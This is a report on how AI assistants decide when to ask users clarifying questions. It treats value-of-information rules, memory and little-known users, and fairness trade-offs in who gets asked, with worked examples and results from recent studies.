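# Directing clarifying questions toward the users an AI system knows least

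## How an assistant comes to know some users less well than others

Most requests to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude leave something out. A person who wants help with a letter to a landlord rarely says how formal it should be, or whether the aim is to win the dispute or to keep the peace. The assistant fills such gaps from whatever evidence it has, and it has far more for some people than for others. Someone who has used it daily for a year has left hundreds of hints, while someone who opened an account this morning has left none. In this report, a well-known user is a person whose wants the system has strong evidence about, and a little-known user is one whose wants it has only weak evidence about.

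One remedy is for the assistant to ask clarifying questions, which it puts to a user before acting to learn what that user wants. Elicitation is the wider term for any deliberate effort to learn what people want, from one such question to a survey. If an assistant asked more questions of the users it knows least, the service they get would come closer to everybody else's. They would also have to do more work to get it, since the users it knows well would get their replies immediately. There are several defensible answers to who should do that work and how much of it. This section concerns separate users of one service, each with their own request. A group that jointly instructs a single agent raises other problems.

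### What it means to hold a belief about a user

In this field a belief is a set of probabilities, one for each thing the user might want. The word implies nothing about minds. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, write it as

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Here $s$ is one possible situation, including the user's goals and preferences, and $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, which consists of what the system has observed, what it has done, and how the user reacted. The formula gives the probability that the user wants this particular thing, given that history.

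An assistant has no history with a new user, so it has to estimate what they want from data on other users. Its starting belief, based on what other users want, is called the population prior. Suppose that 30% of the people who ask for dinner ideas want a meatless dinner. When a newcomer asks, the system starts with a 30% belief that they want one too. The newcomer then mentions having cooked lentils the night before. Suppose that 60% of the people who want a meatless dinner would make a remark like that, and 10% of the rest would. Out of 100 newcomers, 18 would want a meatless dinner and make the remark, while 7 would make it without wanting a meatless dinner. The remark therefore raises the belief to 18 in 25, or 72%, and the system updates from there when it gets another hint. Tang and colleagues' version of this rule also allows for wants that change from one step to the next.

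This calculation uses information about other people in two steps. The 30% comes from them, and so do the 60% and the 10%, which determine what a remark about lentils usually means. Either step can mislead the assistant about a user who differs from most people.

History helps only if the system still has it when the next request arrives, so the makers of assistants have built memory features. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved details, standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. In OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a person who once said they like Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. In one example from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide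 what's in it*, a user asks for an update to a manager, and Claude already has a record of who the manager is and how she likes updates written. Tang and colleagues point out that memory changes only how the system builds its belief, and that a longer memory brings its own problems, including stale information and details that belong to somebody else.

### Why some people stay little known

The most obvious reason an assistant knows some users less well is that they are new. When a student signs up the night before an essay is due, the assistant can rely only on what it expects of users in general. An existing user can also become new again by resetting Claude's memory, which means they will "start from scratch", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

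Rare visits have much the same effect over several years. Someone who opens an assistant each spring for help with a tax form leaves little information about themselves, and that information ages. It may also be deleted. Where an organisation has set its own retention period for chats, Anthropic may delete a memory entry that has gone longer than that period without an update. This is much less likely to happen to a daily user's entries. OpenAI's annual recap for users is a harmless example of the same divide. According to *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the recap is available only to people who have memory switched on and have passed a minimum level of activity.

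An assistant may still know little about people with unusual tastes, however often they use it. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had volunteers ask their own chatbot accounts standard questions in April and May 2025, with personalisation turned on. One question asked for five cuisines. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer, Ethiopian to four and Vietnamese to one. In a separate survey by the same researchers, people wanted personalised food suggestions more often than the volunteers' chatbots gave them. The exact figures should not be applied to the assistants of late 2026, because the model, GPT-4o mini, is long out of date and the study recorded suggestions rather than the probabilities behind them. But any prior drawn from the majority fits the majority, so a lover of Ethiopian food gains nothing when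 the system learns more about everybody else.

Some users have an assistant that keeps no memory of them. They may have chosen this, through the settings or by opening a temporary or incognito chat, or they may never have made a choice. Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for individual subscribers, but in most organisations that existed before October 31, 2026, it stays off until each member turns it on. Claude may therefore remember an employee's personal chats but not their work chats. Wang and colleagues found that 68% of the ChatGPT users in their study did not know that the product had a memory bank, including 55% of those whose bank already had something in it. After looking through their memory banks, 91% said they would go on using memory, but this fell to 26% by the end of the study, after they had seen personalised answers. These are stated intentions, not observed behaviour,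 but they suggest that many people would rather the assistant knew less about them.

An assistant's memory can also cover some subjects well and leave out others, especially personal ones. By default, Claude does not store information about health, religious beliefs, politics and similar matters. A user with a gluten allergy who has not changed that setting has to mention the allergy in each new request for recipes, even if Claude has a full record of how they like spreadsheets laid out.

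Finally, a person may write in a dialect or language that the system handles badly. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert multiple-choice questions from Standard American English into African American English, then gave both versions to seven models. Accuracy fell for every model. GPT-4 dropped from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science questions and from 80.4% to 68.7% on the humanities. All seven models are now old, and because the questions had correct answers, the experiment measured how well the models solved problems, not how well they judged what a user wanted. Still, it is natural to infer that a system that misreads a message will probably also learn less from it about the person who wrote it. A speaker of African American English could then write every day and still be less well known to the system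 than someone who writes just as much in Standard American English.

### Data, uncertainty and loss

It is easy to confuse how much data a system has about a person with how uncertain its belief is, or with how much the person loses because of that uncertainty. The three are often correlated, but they don't have to be.

When a newcomer pastes in a paragraph and asks for the spelling to be fixed, a system can be nearly certain what they want despite having no data on them, because almost everyone who makes that request wants the same thing. A system can also remain uncertain about someone it has a lot of data on. If a daily user wants short replies on some days and long ones on others, with no pattern the system can detect, a thousand chats will leave its estimate of which they want today close to even. Another thousand will not help, but a single question about which they want today would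 settle it.

The user's loss also depends on the stakes, meaning how much better the right action is for the user than the wrong one. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives a low-stakes and a high-stakes example. In the first, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume the city in New York and mention that it can look at another Rochester, since the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. In the second, a text meant for a spouse goes to an ex. The system might be equally unsure in both cases, but the second user stands to lose more. If a user would be just as happy with either reply, nothing is at stake, and it does no harm for the system to be evenly split between them. Tang and colleagues show formally that, for the same probability that a user needs help, a riskier action can change whether the system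 should step in.

A system can be confident and wrong about a user. If it assigns a 97% probability to a person wanting Italian food when they want Ethiopian, its measured uncertainty is very low, but it still makes a bad suggestion. Anyone who looks for badly served users by looking for uncertain beliefs will miss this person.

The question cost is the time, effort and disclosure that a question demands of the user. Comparing it with the benefit of a better reply requires expressing both in the same units. *Proactive Service Agents* gives separate weights to interruption, questioning and lost privacy. The question cost presumably varies from person to person as much as the benefit does. The same question is likely to take more effort for somebody typing on a phone in a second language than for a fast typist at a desk, and a question about health is most burdensome for a person who had hoped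 to keep the subject out of the conversation.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are hypothetical users who have each made a request. The system can send each of them either reply S, such as a short summary, or reply A, such as an annotated version. For both users, the right reply is worth 1 and the wrong reply is worth 0. The system assigns a 95% probability to Ana wanting S and a 60% probability to Ben wanting S.

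The system knows Ana well and Ben poorly. Their stakes are equal, so they differ only in what the system believes about them. The figures don't show how the system arrived at 60% for Ben. He may have joined an hour ago, in a population where six people in ten want S, or he may have used the system for years and wanted S about six times in ten. If the system cannot ask, it will send S to both users.

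### From utility models to assistants that ask

In the 1990s, computer scientists began to treat preference elicitation as a decision problem, in which a program weighs the burden of a question and chooses it as it would any other action. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013), which dates from 1997 and went online later, observed that probabilities stay fairly stable from one problem to the next, while preferences may differ every time. It proposed eliciting preferences step by step, because long questioning does not suit urgent or minor decisions. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) cites the work that followed, including a 1998 paper by Chajewska and colleagues that treated elicitation as classification, and Boutilier's 2002 formulation of it as a sequence of choices under partial information. At about that time,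 recommender systems were also questioning new users. The film site MovieLens, for example, asked them to rate some films before it recommended any. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) addressed which person to ask, with an algorithm that uses people's attributes to pick the one whose answer is expected to give the most information. In tests on synthetic data and a set of sushi rankings, this estimated group preferences more precisely than picking people at random, at moderate sample sizes. Researchers still study which question to ask next, and *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) presents a method that re-ranks the options after every answer and then selects the next comparison.

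Assistants in 2025 and 2026 have brought such questions to a mass public. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the assistant to look for the answer in the context first, and to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. In most cases it should attempt the task and say what further information would help. One of its examples closely resembles the case of Ana and Ben. A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, a name that several sports teams share. If the assistant has no context, it should ask which team the user means, and guessing counts as a violation. If its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan, it may give that team's roster without asking. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the rule on asking.

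The products also ask clarifying questions when a task is long. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that before ChatGPT starts on a research report, it may ask about the user's goals, and it shows a plan that the user can edit. When Claude works as an agent on a task with several valid approaches, it can stop and ask the user multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* notes that it can wait indefinitely for an answer.

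People disagree about which users the system should question. Some would question anyone whose answer is expected to improve the reply enough to justify the trouble of giving it. Others would put more questions to the people the system serves worst, because they think a gain for those people should count for more than an equal gain for someone who already does well. Others see answering as a burden that the system should spread among users, so that those it knows least do not carry nearly all of it. Still others would have the system ask everyone fewer questions and infer more from context and from what people do.

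## Asking only when the answer is worth more than the trouble

The simplest policy is to ask a question whenever the answer would be worth the trouble of giving it, regardless of who the user is. Users the system knows little about will tend to get more questions under this policy, but only because their answers tend to make more difference.

This principle is attractive because the person who takes the trouble to answer a question is also the one who benefits. The system asks only when it expects the benefit to that user to outweigh the trouble, so nobody answers questions for the sake of other users. The principle is much older than chatbots. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how much it is worth paying for a piece of information before acting on it. They called the expected improvement in the action, before subtracting the cost of the information, the value of information.

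### Working out what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the rule for assistants built on language models. The system begins with the value of acting now. It takes each reply $a$ that it could send and averages how good that reply would be over everything the user might want, weighting each possible want $s$ by the belief $b(s)$. The best of these averages is

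$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a)$$

where $U(s,a)$ is what reply $a$ is worth to a user who wants $s$.

Next, the system works out what it would do after each possible answer. An answer $y$ would change the belief from $b$ to $b_y$, and under the new belief a different reply might be best. The system cannot know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability. Subtracting the value of acting now gives the value of information of the question $q$:

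$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Finally, the system subtracts the question cost, $c$. If any question's result is positive, the system asks the question with the highest result, updates its belief and starts again. Otherwise, it sends the best reply it has.

Suppose the system can ask Ana and Ben which reply they want, they always answer correctly, and the trouble of answering takes 0.1 off the value each of them gets. For Ana, sending S without asking has an expected value of 0.95. If the system asks first, it will send the right reply, which is worth 1. The question therefore adds only 0.05, half of what the trouble takes away, so the system sends S without asking. For Ben, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.60, so the question adds 0.40, four times what the trouble takes away. The system asks only Ben, who ends up with 0.90 after the 0.1 is subtracted,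 compared with Ana's expected 0.95.

If the system had asked neither of them, Ben would have been 0.35 behind Ana. The question cuts this gap to 0.05, although the rule isn't designed to close gaps. With two possible replies and a perfectly informative question, the value of information is the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, multiplied by the stakes. With stakes of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the system will question any user for whom it is less than 90% sure of its best guess.

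*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value of information is never negative before counting the trouble of asking. The intuition is that a system can always ignore an answer and send what it would have sent anyway. The proof assumes that the system updates its belief correctly, that the answers come with the probabilities it expects, and that the same replies are available before and after asking. The value is calculated from the system's own expectations, so a system with a wrong belief about a user may assign no value to a question that would have helped a great deal.

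### When little-known users get no question

Now suppose the right reply is worth only 0.2 to Ben instead of 1. The system is as unsure as before, but the question is now worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is less than the trouble it causes. The system therefore gives Ben S without asking, even though S is wrong four times in ten. If the right reply were worth 3 to Ana, the same question would be worth 0.15 for her, and the system would question Ana, whom it knows well, but not Ben.

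This is hard to object to for a single request, since the question would be more trouble to Ben than it was worth. But over ten such requests, his expected loss from wrong replies adds up to 0.8, and still no single request justifies the 0.1 loss from asking him a question.

Unreliable answers are a more serious difficulty, because they can keep the system from asking when a lot is at stake. Suppose Ben's stakes are 1 again, but his answers are right only 70% of the time. Out of 100 people like him, 60 want S, and 42 of them say so. The other 40 want A, and 28 of them say so. If the system follows their answers, it will be right for 70 people, compared with 60 if it doesn't ask. The question is therefore worth 0.10, which only equals the trouble of asking, so the system does not ask. In this set-up, an answer is worth its reliability minus the system's confidence in its best guess, or nothing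 if that confidence is higher. A 70% reliable answer from Ana would be worth nothing.

An answer may be unreliable because the person is writing in a second language, the question uses terms they don't know, or the system misreads a correct answer. The models that did worse on questions in African American English might also misread answers written in it, which would make questions to those speakers worth less. Under the rule, the system could then leave those speakers at 0.60 indefinitely.

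A question is worth nothing if no answer would change the reply. Suppose the system could ask Ben whether he is reading on a phone. There is a one in three chance that he says yes, which would raise the system's belief that he wants S from 60% to 70%. If he says no, it would fall to 55%. The system would send S in either case, so it has no reason to ask.

Two such questions can still be worth asking together. If Ben's answers are right 60% of the time, one answer only matches the system's confidence in S and cannot improve the reply. But if the system asks two questions whose errors are independent, then out of 100 people like Ben, about 14 want A and indicate it both times, while about 10 want S and indicate A both times by mistake. Switching to A after two such answers raises the chance of giving the right reply by 0.048. If the right reply is worth 10, the two questions add 0.48, while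 the trouble of answering them comes to 0.2. Yet a system that looks only one question ahead never asks the first. The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both look one question ahead, which the latter list as a limitation. Users can also go unasked because of how a designer applies the rule. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a system that asks everybody the same number of questions, chosen to maximise average utility, may ask none when few people have unusual wants.

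### Whether a language model can follow the rule

The formulas require probabilities that an assistant can't look up, so Dong and colleagues had the language model estimate them. At each turn, the model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It proposes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and predicts how a user with each of those wants would answer. Then it re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received each answer. The program applies the rule to these numbers to decide whether to ask a question or stop, up to a maximum number of questions.

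They tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both long superseded, in four domains. Two were versions of twenty questions. In one, the model had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess scored 1. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis scored 10. In the third domain, the model predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of the user's earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped online for a user whose request left out details such as size or colour.

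Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information method with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it was sure enough, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. The table gives their results for Gemini on the animal and medical games combined, where the score adds up ten animal guesses and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.

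| Cost per question | Best rival | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The largest gain was about 7% of the scale. When the penalty for asking was highest, the method did worse than a system that never asked anything. With accurate estimates this should not happen on average, because the method could also have asked nothing, so the most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its confidence was in fact a poorer guide to its accuracy in the medical task than in the animal game. The method also lost narrowly three other times, by 0.26 points out of 20 in the games with GPT-4.1, and by 0.02 and 0.01 points out of 1 in the shopping task. The count of 18 presumably treats those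 three as draws.

The comparison favored the adjustable rivals, because the researchers tried several settings of each and used the best one, while the method needed no tuning. The method also did well on the flight task, the closest to learning a person's tastes. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.35 against 0.32 for the best rival when a question cost 0.01, and 0.25 against 0.22 when a question cost 0.05. It averaged about 1.5 questions at the lower cost and 0.8 at the higher.

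Two games show how the stakes affect when the value-of-information method stops asking. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, with the model only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. A rule that waited for 90% confidence would have continued to question 17. In the medical game, the same 90% rule would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. The two games were hand-picked, but they illustrate the behaviour that the formula predicts.

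These experiments treated every question as equally burdensome, whoever was answering. Dong and colleagues call this a simplification and note that the rule could use a more realistic measure of burden. They did not compare users the system had a lot of information about with users it had little about, so their results address whether a machine can carry out the rule, and only indirectly whom it would question.

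### When the user can correct the reply

Ben's 0.90 is based on the first reply being final. With most assistants, if he gets a summary when he wanted the annotated version, he can say so and get another reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, accounts for this by comparing two totals. The total for asking is the expected value of the reply once the user has answered, minus the effort of reading the question and writing the answer. The total for replying immediately is the expected value of that reply, plus whatever a second attempt would add after a correction, minus the expected effort of correcting.

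If Ben loses 0.1 when he has to make a correction, the same as when he answers a question, then sending S at once is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96. Asking first is worth only 0.90, because he loses 0.1 every time, whereas he has to make a correction only in the four cases out of ten where the system guesses wrong. Asking first would be better only if he lost more than 0.25 with each correction.

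Acting first is the better policy only if Ben corrects more than five in six wrong replies. If he lets half of them pass, acting first is worth only 0.78, and the system should ask. For the text that goes to an ex instead of a spouse, a correction comes too late to help.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story that has been filmed several times. A language model played the user. With a small Llama model and a generous word limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. Allowing corrections did not save the user effort under the tightest word limit, where the number of questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 but corrections brought the total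 up slightly to 2.2.

The same experiment compared REVOIR, which asks questions based on the value of the information, with a version that tried to become as certain as possible. That version asked up to 9.1 questions when its answer was final, and its best score was 0.540 out of 1, against 0.553 for REVOIR. A model that answered without asking scored 0.495, and one that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619, so the range of scores available to any method was small. A method that sampled 20 lines of reasoning and took a vote scored 0.564, slightly higher than REVOIR, but processed more than three times as much text.

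The gains were larger in a second test, in which an assistant prepared meals for simulated people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR even did about six points better than a policy of always asking. Simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, so the researchers had nine human volunteers check part of the first test. The volunteers agreed with the simulation about whether an answer would have satisfied the user in 72 of 89 conversations. The main findings also held up when the simulated users brushed off one question in five with replies like "I don't remember exactly".

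Not every method considers the stakes. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone did not work, since models either asked about every request or asked too vaguely to recover the missing detail. They therefore trained a model with rewards. One reward depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. Another was a fixed bonus for asking about ambiguous requests, with an equal penalty for asking about clear ones. On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. That is much more selective than asking at random, but the bonus is the same however serious a mistake would be, so the model has no particular reason to question Ana about her important request and let Ben's small one pass.

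Besides asking or guessing, a system may be able to send a reply that covers several possibilities. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat all the methods that asked questions because they listed every film and every Santa, although the scoring helped by not penalising length. Still, if a reply with both a summary and annotations were worth 0.92 to Ben whichever he wanted, it would be better than asking him, which is worth 0.90.

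Or the system can look for the answer in its records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that work for one busy person, and they charge separately for the notification, the answer and the delay. If the missing detail is in the records with probability $p$, and one search finds it there with probability $\alpha$, then after $k$ failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

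$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p$ at 0.6 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of finding the missing detail, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point it is better to ask. An agent that can work on other parts of the task while it waits for an answer may do best to ask sooner, even if it is no more uncertain than an agent that can't. The paper does not compare users with long and short histories, but the formula suggests a difference. Ana's year of conversations may well contain the missing detail, whereas $p$ is close to zero for someone who joined an hour ago. Searching would then spare well-known users some questions, but newcomers hardly any.

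An answer also loses value as a long task goes on, because work done on a wrong assumption is hard to undo. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left a detail out of the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points, in over 6,000 runs. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the goal scored 0.40, while agents that knew it from the start scored 0.80. Agents told a tenth of the way through scored 0.78, but those told three tenths of the way through scored 0.50. Information about a missing input, such as which data to use, lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. Some of these results rest on very few tasks, but they suggest that a system unsure of Ben's goal should ask near the start or not at all.

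### Counting later uses of an answer

In all of this a question has to earn its cost on a single request. Ben's ten small requests show what that misses: if he always wants the same kind of reply, one answer would serve for all ten. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, propose that a system should value a missing preference by all the later tasks in which it could use it. For a preference such as an aisle seat, after $t$ of $T$ tasks, the value of asking is

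$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_{t+1} + g_{t+2} + \dots + g_T\right] - C$$

Here $g_k$ is how much better the system would do on task $k$ if it knew the preference, $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value, and $C$ combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosing something personal. The user bears $C$ only once, while the gains add up across tasks. If each relevant task gains the same amount $g$, asking is worthwhile exactly when the expected number of relevant tasks is greater than $C/g$.

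In the paper's example, knowing the preference improves each task by 0.05, and asking carries a penalty of 0.15, so asking breaks even at three uses. The system should ask someone it expects back four times, for a gain of 0.20, but not someone it expects back twice, for a gain of 0.10. A system that considers only the current task would ask neither person, because the 0.05 gain is smaller than the penalty.

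The formula omits the answer's benefit to the current task, which the paper leaves to ordinary clarification, but this can be added to the benefit for future tasks. Ben's small request made the question worth 0.08, too little to justify asking him. If the system expects one more request like it, the answer is worth 0.16, which is enough to justify asking. That holds only if Ben wants the same thing both times. If he wants S on some days and A on others, his answer today is a poor guide to what he will want next week, and reusing it adds nothing.

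To find out how often this matters, Wang and colleagues invented users with 27 attributes each, hid about half of the attributes from the system, and gave each user a sequence of up to 20 tasks, such as booking flights and arranging meetings. Over 20 tasks, 576 missing preferences were worth the trouble of asking about and within the system's limit on asking. For 198 of these (34.4%), no single task would have justified the question. A method that counted only a preference's value to the current task acquired 10 of the 198 (5.1%), while the method that also counted later uses acquired 159 (80.3%).

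The difference for users was smaller than these percentages make it look. Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, counting later uses raised the total score after costs from 13.46 to 13.73, or about 2%. Across all 180 test users over ten tasks, the score rose from 6.66 to 6.76, just short of statistical significance. The average user answered 3.7 questions instead of 2.0. A reference method that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks scored highest but acquired only 45% of the 198 preferences, so the realistic method was probably still asking too much. Asking about everything scored 4.92, which was worse than the 6.29 for asking about nothing.

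The formula implies that the system is less likely to question people who use it rarely. The experiment did not test this, because everyone in a given run had the same number of tasks and the system knew how many were left. If two people have the same unknown preference, gain the same amount each time the system gets it right, and find the question equally tiresome, the system asks the one it expects to see often. Someone who uses it once each spring for a tax form keeps getting replies based on what most people want, and the system knows no more about them the next year. Someone whose assistant keeps no memory is in the same position however often they use it, because their answer lasts only as long as the conversation.

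The rule does infrequent users no wrong if the system can tell who will return, because it spares them a question whose trouble (0.15) outweighs its benefit (0.10). But the system has no past visits to go by with a newcomer, so it must rely on what newcomers usually do. Suppose that one newcomer in five will need the preference ten more times and the others will need it once more. The average is 2.8 uses, just below the threshold of three, so the system asks none of them. Asking would have left each future regular 0.35 better off.

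## Asking more of the people who are served worst

Under the value-of-information rule, the system asks no questions of someone who visits once a year with a tax form, or of a newcomer it takes for a passing visitor, and both keep getting replies that suit other people. Some researchers think a system should instead keep asking questions longest of the users it serves worst, because a gain for someone who gets little matters more than an equal gain for someone already served well. They would accept a lower average quality of service in return.

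Park and colleagues are troubled that the mistakes keep affecting the same people, those with unusual tastes. Their mathematical model of the problem shows why a system that maximises the average allows these mistakes, and how hard it is to write a rule that doesn't.

### Two kinds of traveller

A trip-planning assistant might receive requests that each leave $n$ choices open, with two options per choice, such as a cheap hotel or an expensive one. One group of travellers leans towards the cheap option on every choice, and the other towards the expensive one. A frugal traveller may still want one expensive dinner, so each preference flips with a small probability $p$, which Park and colleagues call noise.

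The system knows how large the groups are and how much noise there is, but not which group a given user belongs to. It can't ask about that directly, since the groups may have no name that a user would recognise, and a traveller may not want to disclose how much money they have. It can only ask about $k$ of the open choices and guess the rest. If it guesses wrong on $B$ of them, the user's utility is

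$$U = n - k - B$$

A question therefore costs the user exactly as much as a wrong guess.

In an example with three open choices and no noise, 90% of travellers want everything expensive. If the system asks nothing, it plans an expensive trip, so the majority gets 3, the frugal minority gets 0, and the average is 2.7. If it asks everyone about the hotel, the answer also settles the restaurant and the tour, so everyone gets 3 − 1 = 2. A system that maximises the average will therefore not ask, which leaves the frugal minority with 0.

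The system can't tell the groups apart beforehand, so it has to question everybody or nobody. Asking leaves each member of the majority 1 unit worse off and each member of the minority 2 units better off. Because the majority outnumbers the minority nine to one, asking is the better policy only if a gain to the minority counts more than 4.5 times as much as an equal loss to the majority.

A small minority does better when the task is long, because asking is then more likely to raise the average. Without noise, one question gives everyone $n-1$, while asking nothing gives an average of $n$ times the majority's share. Asking therefore raises the average whenever that share is below $1 - 1/n$, which is two thirds for three open choices and about 97% for thirty. Noise makes questions less useful because one answer reveals less about the other preferences. With a 90% majority and three or six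 open choices, Park and colleagues found no level of noise at which asking would raise the average.

### Counting gains to the badly served more heavily

To represent a concern for the people who do badly, Park and colleagues use a family of formulas that economists have long used to measure inequality:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\,1-\gamma}\Big]$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of user $i$, and $\gamma$ is the inequality aversion, which sets how much extra weight the formula gives to gains for badly served people. At $\gamma = 0$, the formula adds up everyone's utility. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it ranks policies by the product of the utilities. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the formula becomes a maximin rule, which ranks policies by how the worst-served person fares. At $\gamma = 2$, a small gain to a person with a utility of 1 counts 16 times as much as the same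 gain to a person with a utility of 4.

A utility of zero breaks the formula at high values of $\gamma$, so Park and colleagues add 1 to every utility in their treatment of maximin. With that adjustment, the three-choice example compares two policies. Asking one question gives everyone a utility of 3, while asking no questions gives nine people in ten a utility of 4 and the tenth person 1. The table shows the score that, if everyone received it, would be as good as this unequal result.

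| Inequality aversion ($\gamma$) | Equal score as good as asking nothing | Score if the system asks once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.48 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 3 |
| Maximin | 1.00 | 3 |

The no-question policy becomes the worse option when $\gamma$ is just above 2, which is a strong preference for equality. The added 1 affects this threshold, because without it a single person with nothing would make the no-question policy infinitely bad from $\gamma = 1$ upwards.

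### Why extreme aversion stops the questions

Park and colleagues show that in their model, more aversion to inequality doesn't always mean more questions, despite the pattern in the table. With 25 open choices, two equal groups and 10% noise, the best number of questions is 4 at $\gamma = 2$ and 6 at $\gamma = 5$, but only 2 at $\gamma = 10$. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the formula becomes a maximin rule and the best number is zero.

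The cause is noise. However many questions the system asks, there may be someone whose remaining preferences are all the opposite of what it guesses. That person gets $n - k - (n-k) = 0$, so questions can't raise the worst possible result. A maximin rule can then only make this result as rare as possible, and asking questions makes it more common.

When the system asks no questions, it sends everyone the same reply. That reply is wrong on every choice for only one set of preferences, and the system can pick the reply that makes this set as rare as possible. After one question it has two replies, one for each answer, and each is wrong on every choice for a different set of preferences. Two questions produce four replies and four such sets. In Park and colleagues' formulas for two equal groups, each question doubles the chance that a user gets a reply that is wrong on every choice, as long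 as the system asks about no more than half of the choices. With ten choices and 10% noise, the chance is about 6 in a million with no questions, 12 in a million with one and 24 in a million with two.

With no questions, the maximin system plans a trip that is half cheap and half expensive, and the average user gets 5 out of 10. If it asked one question and then planned for the tastes of the group the answer points to, the average user would get about 7.4, although about 4% of users would get nothing. Few people who want to help badly served users would choose the no-question policy, because it makes almost everyone worse off, including most frugal travellers, to avoid a rare failure.

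The result also depends on measuring welfare by what each person ends up with. Park and colleagues choose this measure deliberately and distinguish it from what each person can expect beforehand. If a maximin rule instead compared the two groups' average scores, one question in the same example would raise both averages from 5 to 7.4, so the rule would favour asking it. Comparing averages seems better suited to the worry that an assistant routinely fails frugal travellers, because that worry is about a group's prospects.

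### When a question costs less than it secures

Park and colleagues then used real preferences from a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person as liking their top two and disliking the other eight. A simulated system asked about $k$ of the ten and used the answers to guess the most likely values for the rest. This time the penalty for each question was 0.3, less than a third of the reward for a correct guess.

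With no aversion to inequality, the best number of questions was four. Asking fewer than three did not reveal enough to raise the average at all. Here the best number never fell as aversion increased, rising to nine at $\gamma = 5$ and to all ten at $\gamma = 10$.

The lower question cost explains the difference. If each question costs $c$, a person whom the system gets completely wrong on everything it didn't ask about is left with

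$$n - ck - (n-k) = (1-c)\,k$$

In the travel model $c$ is 1, so this is always zero. In the sushi test $c$ is 0.3, so each question raises what a person is sure to get by 0.7, and full questioning guarantees everyone 7. If $c$ were more than an answer secures, each question would lower the guarantee. A system that applies a maximin rule to individual results will therefore tend to ask about everything if an answer secures more than $c$, and about nothing otherwise. Near that boundary, a small change in $c$ can move the system from asking nothing to asking everything, so the rule is a poor guide for an assistant that can only estimate how much its questions bother people.

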